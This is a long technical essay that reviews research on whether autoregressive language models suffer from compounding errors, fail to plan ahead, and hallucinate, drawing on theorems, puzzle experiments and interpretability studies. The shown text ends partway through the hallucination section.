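A better reason than the formula to worry about long texts is that a model trained by teacher forcing doesn't have to continue its own output until it generates text. If it makes a mistake, it then has to continue text unlike anything in the corpus. Its predictions may be worse there, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias, or error amplification, and Arbuzov and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues with formalizing it.

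The same difficulty arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. A car trained on a careful driver's recordings drifts slightly toward the edge of the road. The driver never drifted that way, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the car drifts further. Suppose the program errs with probability 0.0001 per step and never recovers from an error. On average, it will spend about half a step lost over 100 steps and about 50 steps lost over 1,000, so making the journey ten times as long increases the number of lost steps about a hundredfold.

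For many years theorists thought this quadratic growth was unavoidable when learning from recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the loss used to train language models can avoid it. Their result requires the model class, the set of all distributions the network could represent under some setting of its parameters, to include the data distribution.

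1. Because of the chain rule, training on single tokens estimates a distribution over complete texts.
2. A standard theorem limits how far that estimate can be from the truth. It measures the gap by the squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_x(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)})^2$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. With $n$ training sequences and a class of $|\Pi|$ candidate models, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

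$$D_H^2(p,\hat q) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

3. Here $\hat q$ is the distribution from which autoregressive sampling draws. The bound therefore already covers text that the model generates from its own output.
4. For any way of scoring texts between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's texts can fall below that of the data by at most $D_H$.

Sequence length does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training sequences and $\delta = 0.01$, $D_H$ is at most 0.02. The model's texts score within 0.02 of the real ones on average, whether the sequences are 100 tokens long or 100,000.

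This can hold even if one slip ruins everything. In the simplest case, the text so far always determines the next token, so the model's text and the true text are identical until the model first departs from the data. The chance that it departs somewhere is therefore the same whether the preceding tokens come from the corpus or from the model. Foster and colleagues then treat any departure as if it lost the entire score, so their result doesn't depend on the model recovering. The assumption of a constant $e$ fails because longer training sequences contain more tokens to learn from. The bound on the total chance of departure doesn't grow with length, so the average error allowed per token is inversely proportional to length.

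The guarantee holds only if the network uses the same parameters at every position, as the transformers behind today's language models do. With separate parameters for each position, there is more to learn as texts get longer, and the bound gets worse. The score must also have a fixed range. If a text can earn a point for every token, the possible loss grows with the text's length. The theorem applies only to sequences of the length the model trained on, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps writing long past that point.

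Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by using reinforcement learning to train experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, then training imitators on recordings of the experts. The performance gap between the imitators and the experts did not grow with the length of the task, and on the Atari game it shrank slightly. A simplified language generation experiment gave broadly similar results, though less clearly.

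They also show a limit of online imitation learning, a popular remedy in which the learner acts for itself and the expert says what it would have done in each situation, so the training data includes the learner's own mistakes. When the model class contains the expert, no such method can improve on log-loss training for every class of models. Online imitation learning can still help with particular classes, such as those with separate parameters for each step.

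### When no setting of the parameters fits

Real language models are misspecified, so the condition in Foster's theorem fails in practice. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what happens then. The fair standard is the best model in the class, and they look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(p,\hat q) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{q}\, D_H^2(p,q) + (\text{a term that vanishes with more data})$$

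The approximation factor $C$ measures how much worse the trained model may be than the best one available. For the usual log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose there are only two candidate models, and one document in a hundred is of a rare kind in which the text so far determines every next token. Model A is perfect on the other 99, but gives each correct token in the rare documents a probability of one half, which adds 1 bit per token to its loss on those documents. Model B is slightly wrong about every token of every document, which adds 0.009 bits per token to its loss. Averaged over all documents, A's errors add 0.01 bits per token, more than B's. Maximum likelihood training therefore selects B, however long the documents are.

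For documents of 10 tokens, that hardly matters. The squared Hellinger distance from the data is about 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B. For documents of 1,000 tokens, A's distance is still 0.02, because 99% of what it writes is right. B's distance rises to about 1.6, out of a possible 2, because its small errors add up in nearly every document. Training selected B even though A was a good model, because the log loss penalized A for a thousand bad predictions in each of a few documents.

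But a model can be far from the data without being wrong. B might differ only in using "however" too often and semicolons too rarely. Given enough text, a statistician could tell its writing from real text almost every time, even if every page were true. The theorems limit the worst result over all possible scores, and B may do much better on a test of factual accuracy.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the model position by position, including minimizing a sum of token-wise losses, can amplify error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length, whichever loss is used. However, their proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer, and a mismatch between class and data that is exponentially small to begin with. The result rules out a general guarantee for token-wise training, but it does not show that large language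 models have this problem.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the training data contains enough information to avoid the problem. Their alternative, the $\rho$-estimator, compares candidate models by the probability each gives to a complete sequence and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example it would choose A, because a rare document could count against A only once, not a thousand times. A would still generate text one token at a time, so the problem comes from the objective and the model class, and the sampling loop then turns many slightly wrong predictions into one badly wrong text. The $\rho$-estimator is impractical because it compares every candidate with every other. They show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the token-wise methods, even for a simplified family of models.

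### Models that follow their own mistakes

The theorems concern worst cases. Sinha and colleagues tested actual models on a task they designed to require almost no knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result without writing out intermediate steps.

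They ran it on models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1%, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate is wrong here too, but in this case errors accumulate faster than it implies.

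The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it last reported, so an old error does not automatically make later turns wrong.

With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy dropped, even for the very large models, and it dropped further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce a likely continuation. That seems plausible, since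 a page with several wrong sums probably contains more of them, and even a perfect model of the data might continue it with another wrong sum.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before each answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one without errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from producing likely continuations towards producing correct results. Alternatively, the models may be working out each turn afresh, since the software removes their earlier working from the conversation and their new working doesn't refer back to old answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without the reasoning mode, which supports the second explanation but doesn't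 exclude the first.

Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first, but then their checks took up so much text that they ran out of room. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with LeCun's formula. They gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, two models from 2025 handled far more, with OpenAI's GPT-5 reaching 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 432. Written working adds tokens, so if every token carried the same fixed risk of ruining the answer, it should have lowered accuracy.

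Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and real work can go wrong in many more ways. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about which step was the mistake.

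### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov and colleagues proposed a different repair to the formula in May 2025. They divide the tokens of a text into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and $n-k$ others that grammar and the nearby text largely settle:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They support this with a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But separating key tokens from the rest changes very little by itself. If 18 of 200 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 10%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a correct text is about 0.13, as in LeCun's calculation. If key tokens remain 9% of the text as it gets longer, that chance still decays exponentially.

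The proposal therefore depends on $k$ growing more slowly than the text, or levelling off, while errors on the other tokens nearly disappear. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. That may be true of some texts, but it is hard to believe of a long computer program or a running total, where every new line or number can introduce a new error. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

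They also point out that taking a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when the attempts go wrong in different places. On the running-sum task, however, Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly, and much less than using the same number of tokens for written reasoning.

### Long proofs and the part of the checker

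In 2026, AI agents wrote long proofs of major theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. The program rejects a proof if even one step is wrong, so LeCun's formula should predict an especially low chance of success for this kind of text. With an error rate of 1% per token, the formula gives a chance of less than 1 in $10^{436}$ of writing a correct 100,000-token proof in one go.

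The agents can write the proof in pieces. Suppose it consists of 500 lemmas, or intermediate results, of 200 tokens each. If all of LeCun's assumptions hold within each lemma, an attempt at one succeeds with probability 0.13. The checker rejects the failures and the agent tries again, so each lemma takes about 7.5 attempts on average. The whole proof then takes around 3,700 attempts and 750,000 tokens, and these totals grow in proportion to the proof's length. Errors that the checker catches never enter the text that the next lemma builds on.

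This calculation assumes that somebody has already found a workable division into lemmas, which may be the hardest part. The checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Most writing has no checker, so a model that drafts a legal argument or a history of a war gets no signal when a paragraph contains an error.

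For that reason, Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, not between autoregressive models and some other kind. He proposes measuring how success declines with length and testing whether a model with recovery, like the two-state one above, fits better than $(1-e)^n$. The proofs are evidence that it would for systems with a checker, but we can learn much less from them about a model writing alone.

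LeCun makes a similar distinction. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says, "There's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidates and have a second network pick the best are no longer pure language models. He adds that programs and proofs are special because a machine can run or check them. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview with an investor in his new company, he accepts that language models work well for code and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. He calls written chains of reasoning a very inefficient workaround. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reports in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* that he still considers false statements impossible to eliminate, because nothing in autoregressive generation checks the output against the facts.

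LeCun's main objections in 2026 are different, though. In April he told an audience that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their own actions, as Brown University reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At the end of November the Chinese portal 新浪网 reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is building the alternative he recommends, so he has a stake in the answer. Neither objection depends on $(1-e)^n$, so either could be right even if errors never accumulated. And when a system combines a language model with a proof checker, the part that writes the proof still does so one token at a time, whatever one calls the whole system.

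## Does generating one token at a time prevent planning?

Critics of sequential generation also argue that a model that commits to each word before choosing the next can only improvise. A person writing a mystery, by contrast, usually knows who did it before writing the opening scene. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as anticipating future steps and working out a global solution before producing any output.

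The usual defence is the chain rule. If planners wrote the texts, the next-token probabilities of those texts already reflect the planning. Suppose 90% of people answer a question about which animal has a trunk with "an elephant" and 10% with "a tapir". The correct probability of "an" as the first word is then 0.9, and a model can only arrive at that number if it has some information about the noun before it writes the article. In general,

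$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{Z(x_{\le t})}{Z(x_{<t})}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the total probability of all complete texts that begin with $s$. Every next-token probability therefore depends on how the text could end. Predicting the next token accurately doesn't rule out looking ahead, and often requires it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument compelling but incomplete, because it shows only what a next-token predictor could express. A real model also has to compute the probabilities in the time available, and it has to learn how to do so during training.

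### Tokens that need too much computation

A model cannot simply add up the probabilities of all possible endings. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". This requires summing over every text that ends that way, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise studies models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute, but for which it can still be hard to find the most probable complete text or impose an exact condition on the whole text.

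For some distributions, one can compute the probability of an opening without listing the texts that begin with it. Mazor and colleagues consider a program that turns random numbers into texts so that larger numbers always give texts later in dictionary order. All the numbers that produce texts with the same opening then lie in a single interval, and the length of that interval gives the probability of the opening.

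For other distributions there is probably no shortcut. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula. Lin and colleagues imagine a collection of texts, each a formula followed by a setting that satisfies it, with the setting written in 1s and 0s. For any given formula, all satisfying settings are equally likely.

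A program can easily check whether a complete text belongs to this collection. An autoregressive model has a harder task, because it must give a probability for the first digit as soon as the formula ends. For any formula $\varphi$, we can build a new one, "either $A$ is false or $\varphi$ is true", where $A$ is a new variable that comes first in the answer. The new formula always has a solution, because setting $A$ to false satisfies it. It has a solution with $A$ true only if $\varphi$ has a solution, so the correct probability that the first digit is 1 is above zero exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. A model that always got this right would have solved the satisfiability problem.

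Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model can match this distribution unless its running time or parameter count grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof relies on an unproven but widely held assumption in complexity theory, written $\mathrm{NP} \not\subseteq \mathrm{P/poly}$. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to every setting of the parameters. For some distributions, even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

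This is a real limit on sequential generation, but it has little bearing on ordinary planning because it concerns the hardest cases as texts grow without bound. People can plan even though they cannot solve arbitrary satisfiability problems in their heads, and a model might likewise plan a sonnet well and still fail on these formulas.

The limit also assumes that the model must answer straight away. Lin and colleagues show that the limit doesn't apply if the model can first write intermediate text that doesn't count as part of the output. For instance, a model could easily write down a setting of the variables and then compose a formula that this setting satisfies. If the model is given the formula instead, it may need very long intermediate text to find a setting that satisfies it. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can carry out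 any computation that a computer can if it keeps adding symbols to its own input with no limit on length.

The intermediate text helps only if it comes before the answer. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text after the answer adds no power, since the model must already have computed the answer's probabilities without it. When a chatbot gives a verdict and then explains it, the explanation doesn't help it reach the verdict.

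Lin and colleagues also describe two ways to avoid this limitation without intermediate text. A model can score complete texts instead of next tokens, but then it can't generate them efficiently. Or it can store precomputed answers in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### A puzzle that is easy backwards

Bachmann and Nagarajan studied whether training teaches a model to plan. They designed a puzzle, the path-star graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node and never meet again. The model has to find the path that ends at a given goal.

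Suppose the centre is 7 and there are two paths, 7 → 3 → 12 → 40 and 7 → 25 → 8 → 31. The input lists the six connections in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (31). The correct output is 7, 25, 8, 31. Working forwards from 7, the model has to explore both paths before it can choose the first step. Working backwards from 31, it has no choices to make, because only 8 leads to 31, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25.

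Teacher forcing interferes with learning this. When the model is trained to predict 8, its input already contains the correct nodes 7 and 25. It can find the connection that starts at 25 and copy the node at the other end without knowing the goal. The same shortcut works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

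The trick fails at the first step, since 7 leads to both 3 and 25. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal. But once it predicts the later nodes with the trick, predicting them no longer trains it to find the backward route, and the only remaining feedback is whether the first step was right. Suppose the path has five links and the network has ten candidate operations for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations finds the right first step, and a combination with four correct operations does no better than a guess, so training, which works by small improvements, has none to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this first step the "indecipherable token". They argue, without a formal proof, that under some assumptions the search time grows exponentially with the length of the path.

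For each shape of graph, they trained models on 200,000 examples with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the larger pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running memory forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. For GPT-2 Large, the percentages of correct answers were:

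| Paths | Nodes per path, including the centre | Ordinary training | Training on the first step alone | True prefix hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With $d$ paths, ordinary training gives an accuracy of about $1/d$, the same as picking a path at random. Mamba did no better, scoring 48.5% on two short paths and 20.2% on five. On most of the graphs, the models fitted their training examples perfectly, so they had memorized the first steps without learning a method for finding them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found chance-level accuracy.

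Other measurements support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. (On the graphs with 20 paths, the models struggled even to fit the training data.) When they supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy. Compounding errors therefore cannot explain the failure, because the model goes wrong at the first step and then follows the wrong path with few further mistakes.

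In principle, maximum likelihood favours planning here. A model that guesses among $d$ paths loses $\log_2 d$ bits on the first step (one bit for two paths), while a model that traces the path backwards loses nothing. The best possible next-token predictor would therefore solve the puzzle, but ordinary training on these examples doesn't find that predictor.

### Changing the training but not the generation

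The simplest fix is to have the model write the path backwards, starting from the goal. GPT-2 Large then solves every version of the puzzle, and the smaller models solve all but the one with 20 paths. The model still generates one token at a time and is still trained with teacher forcing, so neither causes the failure by itself. Learning fails when the text puts a decision before the steps that explain it and teacher forcing then reveals those steps one by one.

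Another repair, called teacherless training, replaces the correct answer in the model's input with a row of identical dummy tokens. The model must then predict every node from the graph alone, because it has no answer to copy from. GPT-2 Large learned most of the puzzles with short paths this way, and it became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. On the hardest graphs it could not even fit the training data. The small transformer learned only the simplest version, and Mamba learned none.

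But teacherless training also changes generation, because at test time the model again receives dummy tokens in place of its own earlier output. The method's success confirms that the shortcut caused the failure, but it cannot show that ordinary sampling is compatible with planning.

Huang and colleagues provide that evidence using multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models have adopted. The network has $k$ output heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead. If $q_m$ stands for the probabilities from head $m$, the loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

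$$-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t}\Big[\log q_1(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) + \dots + \log q_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})\Big]$$

With $k=1$ this is the ordinary next-token loss. With $k=2$, a second head has to predict 8 when the answer so far contains only 7, so it cannot copy from the connection that starts at 25. After training, Huang and colleagues ignore the extra heads and generate one token at a time, as usual. On graphs with two five-node paths, ordinary training stayed at 50% however many examples they used, while training with $k=2$ reached 100% with half a million examples. The sampling procedure was the same in both cases, so generating one token at a time did not cause the failure.

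They also worked out how a very small, two-layer transformer solves the simplest version. The first layer looks up the goal, and the second finds the node that leads to it. Under ordinary training, each layer's training signal depends on the other layer, because neither is useful until the other works. The extra head trains the first layer directly to find the goal, and the second layer can then learn to use that result. A larger, eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns.

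Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helps only because it blocks the shortcut. They used a binary tree, where the path forks at every intermediate node and the correct prefix never reveals the next step. Ordinary next-token training began to learn this task and improved with more data and larger models, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut is only part of its advantage.

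The benefit varies a lot between tasks. In Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% when the model trained on seven tokens at a time. On small satisfiability problems it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept the ordinary loss and changed only the data. They copied a few nodes from later in the path and inserted them, between special markers, just before the first decision. They then mixed these altered examples with normal ones and trained with teacher forcing. With five-node paths, accuracy under normal generation rose to 100%, from 50% on graphs with two paths, 20% on graphs with five and 5% on graphs with 20. With two ten-node paths, accuracy under normal generation stayed at about 50%, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model first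 wrote a subgoal of its own. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' point that intermediate text helps if it comes before the answer.

These results may not carry over to large language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say a model that has already learned path-finding from worked examples might solve the puzzle. The successful repairs also depend on the training conditions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that two other methods reported as successful were trained on fresh graphs in every batch, and that they did less well with the original 200,000 fixed examples.

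Bachmann and Nagarajan also speculate about fiction. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to have been a double agent. The author must have decided on the secret before writing the betrayal. A model trained on such stories could learn to predict the revelation from the betrayal already in its input, without learning to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation. The worry is reasonable, but they have not tested it, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

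### Original combinations

Some planning tasks have many right answers, and the hard part is finding new ones. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small artificial tasks of this kind, loosely modelled on wordplay and puzzle design.

In one task, the model learns about a hidden network of parents and children from examples that list two siblings followed by their parent. It then has to produce new triplets. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to writing a pun, where the punchline comes last but the writer has to think of it first. In another task, the model must produce triangles, meaning three nodes that are all connected to each other. Two more tasks require lists of connections that form a circle or a line when put in the right order.

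Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. If a model produces 100 triplets, of which 20 are invalid, 30 copy the training data and 10 repeat other new ones, its score is 0.4. A fine-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters scored higher with teacherless training than with next-token training on all four tasks, and it copied less from its training data. Diffusion models also did better than models trained to predict the next token.

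These results are less dramatic than those on the path-star graph, because next-token training does learn the tasks, though less well from the same amount of data. They are more troubling in one respect, because reversing the text no longer solves the problem in general. Putting the parent first should make the sibling task easy, but the three nodes of a triangle all play the same role, so no ordering removes the need to coordinate them.

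In the 2026 conference talk *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan drew the stronger conclusion that standard autoregression is "fundamentally myopic". The experiments support a narrower claim about next-token training. A diffusion model differs from a standard autoregressive model in both training and generation, so its better score doesn't show which difference matters. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the training was enough for an autoregressive model to look ahead.

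Nagarajan and colleagues did find a problem with how models usually introduce randomness. If a model could write many different puns, the correct probabilities for the first word have to combine all of them, which is a lot to compute at once. It is easier to pick one pun and then write it. They encouraged this by putting a random string in front of each training example and a new one in front of each request. The models then produced varied and original answers even with greedy decoding, and in some cases did better than with ordinary sampling. They conjecture that the random string lets the model settle on an idea before the first word.

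### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Artificial puzzles can show that a training method fails, but not what large models in everyday use do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a man who saw a carrot, ended in "grab it", and the model, using greedy decoding, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

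To check whether the model planned its rhyme in advance, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for part of the network, in which 30 million "features" stand for patterns such as a particular word or topic. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. According to Anthropic, its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought until the end of the line, where it would pick a word that rhymed and made sense.

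An active feature might have no effect on the output, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the original model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature taken from another poem, then measured how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. The change had a strong effect at the line break and none at the other tokens they tried. The word prepared at the line break therefore helped determine how the line ended. They also report that the model used the planned word to compose the words leading up to it.

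This is good evidence of planning as Huang and colleagues define it, but only over a single line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have failed to detect a plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are.

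Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in many more models using a simpler method. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. The method averages a model's internal activity for each of two different rhymes or answers, then adds the difference between the averages to the model's activity during a new task. This could change the rhyme or answer the model produced, as well as the words leading up to it, such as the choice between "a" and "an" before the name of an animal. *What's the plan?* presents the method as a way to check the Claude result that scales easily to many models.

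Claude 3.5 Haiku generates one token at a time, so the couplet shows that a model can plan while generating text this way. It does not show that maximum-likelihood training produced the planning, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model after its base training, and the fine-tuning might have created the mechanism, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

A plan also doesn't have to be good. On the path-star graph, a researcher could probably tell from the network's activity which path it was about to follow, even though the choice of path would be random. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point about earlier work that recovered future tokens from a model's internal states.

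### Computing early for later tokens

Evidence about the effects of likelihood training alone has to come from models trained no other way. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why the internal state of such a model at one token often contains information about later ones. They considered two explanations. One, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something useless for the current token because it will be needed later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

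Next-token training can reward pre-caching because a transformer's computation at each position can draw on its computations at earlier positions. When the model predicts a later token badly, training adjusts those earlier computations too. The loss is a sum over all the tokens, so a computation that makes the prediction of one token slightly worse can still lower the total if it improves several others.

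Wu and colleagues used what they call myopic training, in which errors on later tokens cannot change the computations at earlier positions. Each position therefore learns only what helps its own prediction. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first tried a task that makes preparation valuable. At each position the network receives a number $x_n$ and a switch. With the switch off, it only has to repeat $x_n$. With the switch on, it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but computing one at each position and storing it is easy. The switch was on with probability $p$:

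| $p$ | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little. The ordinary networks computed each sine in advance, and Wu and colleagues could read the value from their internal states. The ordinary networks learned to do this even at $p = 0.01$, when there is about a 90% chance that they will never need a particular sine.

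In ordinary English the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without preparing anything for later tokens. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what looks like foresight.

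The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes significant in the larger ones. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before the myopic training began. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of undoing what a large model has already learned. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could test planning over a span as short as a couplet but not one as long as a plot.

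The Pythia models were trained only to predict existing text, so the result suggests that likelihood training can produce some early computation without fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues did not test whether that computation includes choosing a later word and writing towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

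## What follows from training a model to match its data?

Critics blame likelihood training for models' false statements and poor performance on unusual problems. Some add that a model trained on human writing can never do better than the people who wrote it. These arguments concern the training target and don't depend on the model writing from left to right. They therefore also apply to masked diffusion models, which, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, differ from ordinary language models mainly in the order of factorization.

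### False statements from true text

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should be expected to hallucinate even if every sentence in its corpus were true, so mistakes on the internet don't fully explain the problem.

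They compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the data distribution and half are random picks from $E$. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ for the share of items it misjudges and $\mathrm{err}$ for the share of false statements in the text it generates. Then

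$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Each half of the test makes up half the items, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share of true text that the model rejects plus the share of false statements that it accepts.
2. The model gives every false statement it accepts a probability above $1/|E|$. If it accepts 10% of the false statements, those statements make up at least 10% of its output.
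3. Suppose it also rejects 20% of true text. If it is calibrated, meaning that the statements it accepts are as common in its output as in the data, then 20% of its output consists of statements it would reject. Very little of that can be true, because there are only $|V|$ true statements and each one it rejects has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the data that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts.

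Suppose the data covers the birthdays of 100 people equally. The model has learned 80 of them and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days for each of the other 20 people. There are 36,400 false statements, so the threshold is 1/36,400. Each date for an unknown person gets a probability of 1/36,500, just under that threshold, so the model rejects 20 true statements and accepts no false ones. Here $\delta$ is zero and $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003, so the bound implies that at least 19.7% of the output is false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a random date is occasionally right.

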